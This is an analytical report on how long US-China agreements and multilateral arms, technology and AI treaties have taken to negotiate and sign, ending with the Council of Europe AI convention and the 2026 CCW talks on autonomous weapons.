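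Officials initialled the maritime text in December, and the two defence ministers, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The short agreement, reproduced in full in the World and Japan Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), provides for annual meetings of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings when both sides want them. It took effect on signature, and either side can leave with three months' notice. The catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of State's *Maritime matters, military safety* (1998) shows that the department published the agreement in its treaty series. An agreement to hold meetings can therefore be a treaty in the international sense, although the Senate never voted on this one.

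The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014) describes the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as an arrangement "to talk about talking", with no rules of engagement and nothing on communication during a crisis. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador could not get the Chinese foreign ministry or military to answer the phone. The two militaries held their first joint search-and-rescue exercise only after eight years of talks. The agreement suggested that meetings could cover how ships should communicate when they encounter each other, but the two sides did not sign rules on encounters until November 2014, almost 17 years later.

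The leaders' hotline took about six months. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright settled the agreement during a visit to China in late April 1998, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998), and the link was in place by the time Clinton visited that June. China's first hotline with a foreign leader, the Russian president, had opened only in early May.

### The defence telephone link

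The two governments took nine months or four years, depending on the starting date, to agree on a telephone line between their defence ministries. The Pentagon formally proposed it in February 2004, after preliminary discussions the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) gave no positive signal until June 2007, when Lieutenant General Zhang Qinsheng said at a conference in Singapore that the PLA would discuss the idea. The table counts from Zhang's statement, just as it counts the US-Soviet Hot Line from the day Moscow accepted an American proposal.

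Zhang expected to settle the matter at meetings in the United States that September. President Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao the same month, but the agreement in principle came only on 5 November, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in Beijing that the two sides had agreed on the link. His counterpart, Cao Gangchuan, added that they still had to finish technical consultations before finalising the agreement, according to the transcript in USC U.S.-China Institute's *US Defense Secretary Gates and PRC Defense Minister Gao, Joint Press Appearance* (2007). Officials completed the agreement in Shanghai, and the Pentagon announced it on 29 February 2008, 116 days after Gates's visit, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* (2008).

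The US-Soviet Hot Line took 14 months from first proposal to signing, while the US-China military hotline took four years. For more than three of those years, the PLA did not want to discuss it. Equipment was not the obstacle, since the US and Chinese presidents had shared a hotline since 1998.

The PLA was slow to use the military hotline with the United States once it existed. An American commander called a Chinese general in May 2008 about delivering earthquake relief. But when Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use the link, and the PLA did not agree to use it until May 2011. In 2015 the two sides negotiated an annex to "improve and normalize" its use in crises, according to the Congressional Research Service.

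### The 2014 memoranda

At a summit in June 2013, Xi Jinping proposed to Barack Obama that their militaries notify each other of major activities and agree on standards of behaviour at sea and in the air. In August the two defence ministers announced that they had accepted the idea and would set up working groups. The militaries signed a memorandum on each subject in November 2014, about 15 months after that announcement and 17 months after Xi's proposal. This report counts the two memoranda as one case because the two sides negotiated them together. War on the Rocks dates them to May 2014, six months too early.

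Both memoranda are voluntary. The negotiators of the rules for encounters could also work from a code for unplanned encounters at sea, which the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the US and China, had approved in April 2014. The Chinese navy had blocked an earlier version in September 2012.

The table omits a later agreement because its starting date is unclear. The two countries' top generals signed it on 15 August 2017 to set up regular talks between their joint staffs, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

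### Nuclear cooperation: four years to sign and twelve more to use

The nuclear cooperation agreement was the slowest of the six. American law required such an agreement before US companies could sell reactors to China. Talks began in 1981, and negotiators initialled a text on 30 April 1984, during Ronald Reagan's visit to Beijing. The governments signed it 449 days later. Between the two dates, Washington sought assurances about China's nuclear exports because of reports that China was helping Pakistan build a bomb.

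Signing the agreement did not allow sales to begin, because Congress made trade conditional on presidential certifications about Chinese conduct, and no president made them for twelve years. RFE/RL reported that in October 1997 Clinton decided China's assurances about ending nuclear cooperation with Iran were enough to lift the ban on sales.

The starting date of 1981 is weak because it marks when talks began rather than a joint public statement. Counting from the initialling would cut the time to about 15 months, but the overall median would stay at 11 months because this case would still be in the slower half.

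### Phase One: 410 days or 96

The Phase One trade deal belongs in the table because it was a binding agreement the two governments reached during a serious dispute. The time it took depends heavily on which starting point is used.

| Start of the clock | Date | Days to signature |
|---|---|---|
| **Truce with a 90-day target** | **1 December 2018** | **410** |
| Agreement to resume talks after a breakdown | 29 June 2019 | 200 |
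| Agreement in principle | 11 October 2019 | 96 |
| Announcement that the deal was final | 13 December 2019 | 33 |

The dispute began in March 2018, when the US trade representative concluded that China was using unfair trade practices, and both countries raised tariffs over the following months. On 1 December, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce over dinner in Buenos Aires. Trump put off a planned tariff increase, and the two sides said they would try to finish a deal within 90 days, by 1 March 2019.

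In late February Trump postponed the deadline, saying the talks were going well. They broke down in May. American officials accused China of withdrawing commitments it had made in the draft, and Trump raised tariffs. He and Xi agreed in Osaka on 29 June to resume talks, but in August Trump announced tariffs on another $300 billion of goods and told American companies to look for alternatives to China. In September China exempted a few American products from its tariffs, and Trump delayed an increase by two weeks as "a gesture of good will", according to *Trump Administration Continues Trade Negotiations with Major Trade Partners* (2020).

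On 11 October Trump announced that the two sides had a deal, "subject to getting written". He said China would buy $40 to $50 billion of American farm products a year, open its markets further to American financial firms and be more transparent about its currency. Two months later, on 13 December, both governments said the agreement was final, although officials still had to translate and check the text. Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed it in Washington on 15 January 2020.

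The negotiation took more than four and a half times as long as planned. New START, which also had a public deadline, overran by half. A forecaster in December 2018 would have had to allow 410 days for a signed text, including 96 after the agreement in principle.

Trump also narrowed the deal by leaving further bargaining over intellectual property and technology transfer to a second phase, which had produced no agreement by the time he left office in January 2021. He avoided a vote in Congress because the main American concession was to reduce tariffs, which the president already had the legal authority to do. Avoiding a vote removed a possible obstacle to the deal taking effect, but it can't explain why the negotiators took 410 days to reach a text.

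### No treaty has limited either country's weapons

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting weapons. Both have joined multilateral ones, but with each other they have mostly relied on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications. These make accidents less likely but don't limit what either side can build.

The 1985 nuclear agreement comes closest to a binding limit. It barred China from using American-supplied nuclear material and technology for weapons or other military purposes, but it didn't limit the size of China's arsenal or what China could build without American supplies.

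In June 1998 Clinton and Jiang announced that their countries would not target each other with strategic nuclear weapons (Beijing Review, 2009). The Pentagon's strategy report that year called this "symbolic". Neither country gave up any missiles or could check where the other's were aimed. At the same summit the presidents issued joint statements on biological weapons and landmines (The White House, 1998), but these supported multilateral efforts and set no new limits for the two countries.

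The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft restricted behaviour more directly. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its own companies. The two governments published separate accounts and signed no treaty. The table excludes the understanding because it was a political commitment.

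The two governments also reached the cyber understanding quickly. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington on 9 September, while the Obama administration was considering sanctions, and the presidents announced the understanding 16 days later. Only the year before, China had suspended its participation in a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the PLA. But the two governments had to agree only on a short description of forbidden conduct. They did not limit their hacking capabilities or arrange inspections.

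Trump has sought a nuclear arms reduction treaty with both China and Russia since his first term. China has consistently refused to join such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. When the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

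The US and Chinese governments appear never to have jointly announced that they would negotiate a bilateral limit on weapons. It would therefore be misleading to treat this history as a long run of failed negotiations, and there are no cases from which to calculate a success rate or estimate how long such a treaty would take. The absence of any joint announcement suggests that getting both governments to make one would be a large step in itself.

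### The 2026 memorandum is still unsigned

The newest case began with Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but gives no deadline.

The two militaries already had a working group on crisis communications, which first met by teleconference a few days before the 2020 US presidential election, the South China Morning Post reported. The group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry said afterwards that the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed.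 The ministry did not announce a signing.

Negotiators were reportedly trying to finish the memorandum before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, attributes the slow progress to disagreement among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department about how much the memorandum should cover. China had proposed it and was keen to have it. In the talks on the defence telephone link, the Chinese side had caused the delay.

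No signing was reported at the summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says the Chinese account of the results included an action plan for the relationship and more cooperation on AI and drug control, but the article mentions no memorandum. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) repeated the November report that the militaries were still working to finalise the memorandum. It appears to be unsigned as of 5 December, 70 days after the announcement.

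It is too early to call the memorandum slow, because all six signed agreements in the table took longer than 70 days. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A signing there would come after about 80 days, roughly matching the maritime agreement, the fastest of the six. If the memorandum instead took the median time for the four earlier military agreements, the two sides would sign it in early May 2027.

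During the week of the Shenzhen summit, US and Chinese military officers met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement and reviewed how well both sides were following the 2014 rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The unresolved question seems to be how much a new text should add to those arrangements.

### How much can six cases show?

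Three of the six agreements took less than a year, and five took about 15 months or less. Six cases are too few to turn these fractions into reliable probabilities.

If the six durations were independent draws from the same distribution, each would have a one-in-two chance of falling below the true median, and the chance that all six fell on the same side of it would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 3%. One could therefore be about 97% confident that the true median lies between the shortest case, at 82 days, and the longest, at about four years. The actual confidence should be lower because the cases are not independent. The maritime agreement and the leaders' hotline came out of the same summit.

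The overall median is 11 months, but it rises to about 15 if the defence telephone link and the 2014 memoranda are measured from their first proposals. It falls to about five months if measurement starts from the agreement in principle, wherever there was one, and from the initialling of the nuclear agreement.

Adding the unsigned memorandum as a seventh case will not change the 11-month median much. The median will be between 272 and 410 days whether the two sides sign next week or never. A larger problem is that this median, like the 34-month one for the agreements with Moscow, covers only negotiations that ended in a signature.

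## How long have multilateral weapons and technology treaties taken?

Most treaties on dangerous weapons and technologies have many members. The table below covers nine cases. It counts the two conventions that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident as one case because the same experts drafted them together. The next section covers the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the talks on autonomous weapons, along with other AI agreements.

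Each duration runs from the day the governments or international body behind a treaty publicly decided to seek it, often through a United Nations (UN) resolution, to the day the treaty opened for signature. The last column covers only signatures, because a state that misses the signing period can usually still join later by accession.

| Treaty | Declared intent | Opened for signature | Days | Signed by the US and China? |
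|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 7 May 1966 | 27 January 1967 | 265 | US only |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4 December 1961 | 1 July 1968 | 2,401 | US only |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 July 1969 | 10 April 1972 | 1,005 | US only |
| Nuclear accident conventions | 21 May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 128 | **Both** |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 (first promise 10 April 1972) | 13 January 1993 | about 9 years (7,583 from promise) | **Both** |
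| Comprehensive Test Ban | 10 August 1993 (first promise 5 August 1963) | 24 September 1996 | 1,141 (12,104 from promise) | **Both** |
| Landmine ban | 5 October 1996 | 3 December 1997 | 424 | Neither |
| Cluster munitions ban | 23 February 2007 | 3 December 2008 | 649 | Neither |
| UN cybercrime convention | 27 December 2019 | 25 October 2025 | 2,129 | China only |

The median is two years and nine months, almost the same as the 34 months for the agreements between Washington and Moscow.

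Several of the starting dates are disputable. No joint statement marks the beginning of the Outer Space Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention, so the table uses the date of one government's proposal (President Johnson's for the first and a British draft for the second). The Soviet Union did not accept a separate treaty on biological weapons until March 1971. Counting from then would shorten that case to about a year and lower the overall median to 21 months.

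The counts for the complete test ban and the chemical weapons treaty may instead start too late. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 included a promise to keep negotiating a complete ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included a similar promise on chemical weapons. But the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, did not authorize negotiations on a chemical weapons ban until 1984 or on a complete test ban until 1993. SALT II also began with a promise in an earlier agreement, but those talks opened within six months. Counting from the promises would leave the overall median unchanged.

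The Outer Space Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit, is the fastest of the arms treaties in the table. Its negotiators could build on the Partial Test Ban, which had already prohibited nuclear tests in space and so eased Soviet concerns, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They also had drafts from both Washington and Moscow, submitted in 1966. *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Dembling, 1997) dates the agreement among the 28 members of the UN's space committee to 8 December 1966. Representatives of 60 countries signed the treaty in Washington 50 days later, according to a note to *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* (Johnson, 1966).

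### The nuclear accident conventions: 128 days

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. On 5 May, G7 leaders called for a convention, to be drawn up "with the least possible delay", that would commit its parties to report nuclear accidents (*Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international early-warning system in a television address on 14 May (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings*, 1986). The White House said the same day that his suggestions deserved serious consideration (Speakes, *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*, 1986).

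A week later, on 21 May, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy, decided to convene government experts to draft two conventions. One would cover notifying other countries of an accident, and the other would cover helping the country affected. The table counts from this decision. Counting from the explosion would give 153 days, so the choice of starting date matters much less here than for most treaties.

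Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and approved both texts on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The notification convention is short. A country must tell others "forthwith" about an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, and give the accident's time, place and nature. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather that will carry the material. Each member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one available around the clock.

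The hardest question was whether to cover accidents with nuclear weapons. The American expert told the final session that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. He then accepted a compromise from the Dutch chairman, an article under which countries *may* report other kinds of nuclear accident. The Chinese expert said his government was prepared to report weapons accidents under that article. Italy wanted a broader duty to report and reserved its position. Iran complained that two countries had prevented full coverage but did not block the compromise.

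The IAEA's member states adopted both conventions on 26 September, and fifty countries signed them that day, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, according to the IAEA's *List of Signatories* (1986). The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) called four months an "unusually short time". It also reported that all five states with nuclear weapons had pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. Members put off a Dutch proposal to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

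The experts had earlier texts to work from. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes model agreements on emergency assistance that the IAEA circulated in 1967, and guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on assistance and on reporting accidents. The Soviet Union had helped to write the reporting guidelines. Much of the substance existed before the accident, but governments had not been willing to turn it into a binding convention. Counted from 1967, the process took 19 years. The 128 days show how fast governments can move after a disaster when they already have a text to adapt, but are weak evidence of how long they would take in an ordinary year.

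Governments also moved quickly because they put off the harder question of how safe reactors should be. IAEA members did not start work on a reactor safety convention until September 1991, and it opened for signature three years later, in September 1994. Their convention on warnings had taken about four months.

These conventions are the closest match in the table to an agreement on warning other countries about AI incidents. Such an agreement could contain much the same terms, including a duty to report quickly, a list of facts to share, a contact point and perhaps a voluntary clause for military systems. There are two important differences. First, the IAEA already had member states, technical staff and a place to meet. Second, a country that hides a large radioactive release can expect its neighbours to detect it, whereas a serious AI incident might leave nothing for other countries to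 measure. A government may be less willing to promise disclosure if it thinks it could keep an incident secret.

### The landmine ban: 14 months without the largest military powers

Supporters of a landmine ban first sought it through a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, India, China and other opponents of a ban used the consensus rule in April 1996 to weaken the convention's protocol on mines until it imposed almost no effective limits.

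Canada then invited governments to Ottawa from 3 to 5 October. Forty-eight of them agreed to a declaration calling for a binding ban as soon as possible, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, added Canada's own deadline, asking governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* reports that the committee's president and the UN secretary-general supported him at once.

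The next fourteen months went largely to plan. Ten countries, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, formed a core group to promote the treaty, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official history. Experts discussed a text in Vienna in February 1997 and verification in Bonn in April. Governments met again in Brussels in June and completed the treaty in Oslo between 1 and 18 September, according to the convention's list of meetings. Signing began in Ottawa on 3 December.

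The United States never fully committed to the Ottawa process on landmines. It joined Canada in proposing a UN resolution for "an effective, legally binding international agreement", which passed in December 1996 by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. But the Clinton administration attended the Ottawa meetings only as an observer and argued that the Conference on Disarmament was the right place to negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Russia first sent an observer in June 1997, and China stayed away. The US example shows forecasters that a government can sponsor a call for a treaty and still not sign the treaty that follows.

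On 18 August 1997 the United States announced that it would take full part in the Oslo conference after all, but it withdrew about a month later. The Acronym Institute reported that the episode was distracting but did not substantively change the final draft. The same American objections could have delayed the treaty for years in a forum that decided by consensus.

The landmine ban took only 14 months, probably mainly because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. They also had less to settle among themselves, because the treaty does not give inspectors the kind of access that the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The cluster munitions ban is the best test of this explanation. In February 2007, a group of governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude that treaty by the end of 2008, again without the three powers. They opened it for signature 21 months later,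 meeting their deadline as the landmine group had.

This speed came with limited membership. In January 2018, 164 states belonged to the landmine treaty, and the Arms Control Association listed the United States, Russia and China among the 34 that had not signed. Supporters can choose this route when a treaty would be useful without the largest military powers. A US-China agreement needs both countries, so neither 14 months nor 21 months is a sensible starting estimate for one.

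### The Chemical Weapons Convention: the cost of inspections

In the 1960s diplomats usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969, and the resulting convention, which had no verification measures, opened for signature 1,005 days later, in 1972. The talks on chemical weapons, which aimed for a treaty with strong verification, went on for another two decades. The OPCW (2020), which implements the chemical treaty, describes those talks as "progressing in fits and starts".

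Several governments submitted drafts of a chemical weapons treaty in the 1970s, and the United States and the Soviet Union held their own talks from 1976 to 1980, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The two countries discussed many of the ideas in the final treaty, including controls on precursors, the chemicals from which weapons are made, and an international secretariat to oversee the rules. They also discussed routine and challenge inspections, according to the Indian National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Genesis and Historical Development*. In a challenge inspection, a member that suspects a violation demands that inspectors visit a site in another member's territory.

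The Conference on Disarmament set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 but did not ask it to negotiate the ban itself until 1984. The United States presented a draft convention that same year, and the negotiations took about nine more years.

One obstacle was Soviet resistance to surprise inspections. In an interview with ADST, which collects the memories of US diplomats, an American negotiator recalled thinking his Soviet counterpart was joking when he said, probably at their second or third meeting, that Moscow would accept them.

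After the Soviet acceptance, governments still had to agree on what inspectors could see. A chemical plant or military base may hold commercial or defence secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and a government that wants to search its rivals' sites must open its own. In December 1990, a little over two years before the signing, *Inspections on Request*, by the British delegation's technical adviser, still described the scope of challenge inspections as a particular difficulty (Cooper, 1990). Governments had first thought of these inspections as a dramatic last resort.

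Some governments tested the rules on their own sites. A 1991 Conference on Disarmament report lists papers on two practice challenge inspections that Germany and Britain ran together, and on a trial inspection in New Zealand. This work took time, but it let delegations learn which procedures were practical before agreeing to them. A 1992 negotiating paper from the Conference described the effort as unique in its "duration and intensity".

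The biological and chemical weapons treaties make a rough natural experiment, because they started as one subject and their designs differed mainly in verification. The biological treaty took 1,005 days and the chemical treaty about nine years. Inspections probably account for less than the full difference of about six years, because armies valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, a large civilian industry handles the same chemicals, and the negotiators had to wait for Soviet policy to change under Gorbachev. However, START I, whose negotiators also had to devise much of an inspection system, took nine years and two months between only two countries.

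The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows that agreeing on verification doesn't always take so long. The treaty includes a worldwide network of monitoring stations and inspections on members' territory, yet it opened for signature a little over three years after the Conference on Disarmament received its mandate. Scientists working under the Conference had studied seismic detection of tests since 1976, so much of the technical work was done before the mandate.

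### The cybercrime convention: nearly six years over American objections

The United States opposed the start of the cybercrime convention, which moved much more slowly than the landmine ban. Russia sponsored the resolution that launched it, with China's support, and the UN General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions (Paganini, 2019, *UN approves Russia-Cina sponsored resolution on new cybercrime convention*). The drafting committee first met in May 2021, 17 months after the vote, for three days of organisational business, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

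Many governments that had voted against the project, including the United States, then joined the negotiation to influence the text, whereas most skeptical governments had stayed out of the landmine talks. An initiative can begin without a major power's consent and still move slowly if its opponents take part in drafting.

According to UNODC, the General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, but the convention did not open for signature until 25 October 2025. This ten-month gap is the longest in the table. Signing began 76 days after the Oslo conference ended for the landmine ban, and 14 days after the General Assembly adopted the text for the test ban. A forecaster should therefore check the date of the signing ceremony before assuming that a finished multilateral treaty will soon be signed.

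At the ceremony in Hanoi, 71 states and the European Union signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, according to the United Nations. China and Russia were among them. The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* reports that the State Department said the United States was still reviewing the treaty. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, and that the United States had still not signed. It can sign until 31 December.

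### Do treaties take longer when the United States and China both sign?

| Group | Treaties | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 2 years 9 months | 128 days to about 9 years |
| US and China both signed | 3 | 3 years 1 month | 128 days to about 9 years |
| Only one signed, or neither | 6 | 2 years 3 months | 265 days to 6 years 7 months |
| US and Soviet Union or Russia both signed | 6 | 2 years 11 months | 128 days to about 9 years |

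The median time for the three treaties that both the United States and China signed was ten months longer than the median for the others. This is weak evidence that having both countries in a treaty slows it down, because the three include the fastest and slowest cases in the table. Their median is the time for the Comprehensive Test Ban, which depends on counting from 1993. Counting the test ban and the chemical treaty from their first promises would raise the median from about three years to 20 years and 9 months.

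By the same reasoning as for the six US-China agreements, three independent cases would give only 75% confidence that the true median lies between the shortest time and the longest, here four months and about nine years. That range is too wide to help much with a deadline one or two years away.

China's missing signatures also have different causes. Beijing chose not to sign the landmine and cluster munitions bans. But the government in Taiwan signed the space, non-proliferation and biological treaties in China's name when they opened for signature. Beijing, which took over China's UN seat only in October 1971, joined those three treaties between 1983 and 1992. It had little or no part in negotiating them, so they do not show how fast a treaty moves when Beijing decides to stay out. If they count as treaties that both countries eventually joined, the median for that group is 35 months, compared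 with 21 months for the three treaties that one or both have stayed out of.

In the three negotiations that ended with both the United States and China signing, diplomats from other countries helped settle the text, so the two governments did not have to do it between themselves. A Dutch chairman found the compromise on weapons accidents in 1986, and another Dutch diplomat put together the final text of the test ban in 1996. A German ambassador chaired the last year of the chemical weapons talks. Two governments negotiating alone would have no chairman from a third country unless they invited one.

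## How long have AI agreements taken so far?

Governments have completed one binding multilateral treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, about two years and eight months after drafting began and five years after the first preparatory work. Other efforts have led to unsigned declarations, new United Nations bodies and further talks on autonomous weapons. The United States and China have endorsed some of the same declarations, but no AI treaty has both their signatures.

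### The Council of Europe convention: drafted in under three years, still not in force

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union (EU). In September 2019 its governments set up a temporary committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The committee produced a feasibility study in December 2020 and, a year later, a list of possible elements for a treaty. A new committee took over in 2022 to draft the treaty.

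All 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other states helped draft the treaty, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The list published by Data Phoenix shows that the 11 included the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the signing ceremony in Vilnius followed 111 days later.

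The start of drafting in early 2022 is a better starting date than 2019, when governments asked only whether a treaty was worth having. Measured from 2022, the convention took almost the same time as the median of two years and nine months for the nine multilateral treaties on weapons and technology.

One of the main disputes was whether the binding rules should cover private companies. The EU wanted them to, while the United States and some other non-European governments wanted the rules to cover public bodies only. Under the compromise, the convention's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each government must also address the risks from other companies, but can do so by applying the same rules or taking other measures.

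Three parties to the negotiation have declared how they will cover private companies, according to the official record in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The drafters finished in time for the 2024 ministerial meeting by leaving this choice to each government, so the dispute probably weakened the treaty more than it delayed it.

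The negotiators also left most security matters out. Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. National defence is outside its scope, and so is most research on unreleased systems. A US-China agreement on dangerous AI would probably have to deal with all three, so the convention's timetable is weak evidence of how long such an agreement would take.

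Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the 21 are Council of Europe members, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of just over three months, according to the Council of Europe. The October 2026 copy of the official table lists only the EU as having ratified. The EU ratified 617 days after signing, and doing so required a vote in the European Parliament. The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

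The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the convention needs but not towards the three that must come from members. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, those three must come from the 15 members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

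Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties, which would interpret the treaty once it was in force and could gradually create shared expectations about how to apply it. A government that has only signed can already say it supports the first binding AI treaty.

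By 5 December 2026 the convention had been open for signature for 27 months, nearly as long as it took to draft.

### Autonomous weapons: twelve years of talks before a mandate to write a text

Autonomous weapons are systems that can select and attack targets without further human control. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision.

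Experts met informally to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's review conference, normally held every five years, then set up a formal expert group in December 2016. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and the parties did not commit to negotiating a treaty.

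Progress since then is easiest to see in the instructions that governments have given the experts.

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| December 2016 | Continue in a formal expert group |
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
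| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years |

Governments took 13 years to move from discussing the subject to asking for an instrument, and they still have not said whether it should be binding. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules at the 2021 review conference.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called on governments to conclude a legal instrument by 2026. Governments responded the next month with the mandate to formulate elements. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticised the mandate for tying the CCW to a low level of ambition until 2026. The campaign group was right about the deadline, but the appeal was never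 a declared intent because the governments concerned had not accepted it.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments then had to decide what to do with it at the review conference in Geneva that November. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, instead suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes both plans and reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

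About 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority had to keep weakening its proposal. The fullest account of the last night is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account quotes the successive drafts:

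- On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which later became simply a "protocol".
- The protocol then became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

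Løvold attributes the last changes to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said more cautiously that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that campaigners called the mandate watered down.

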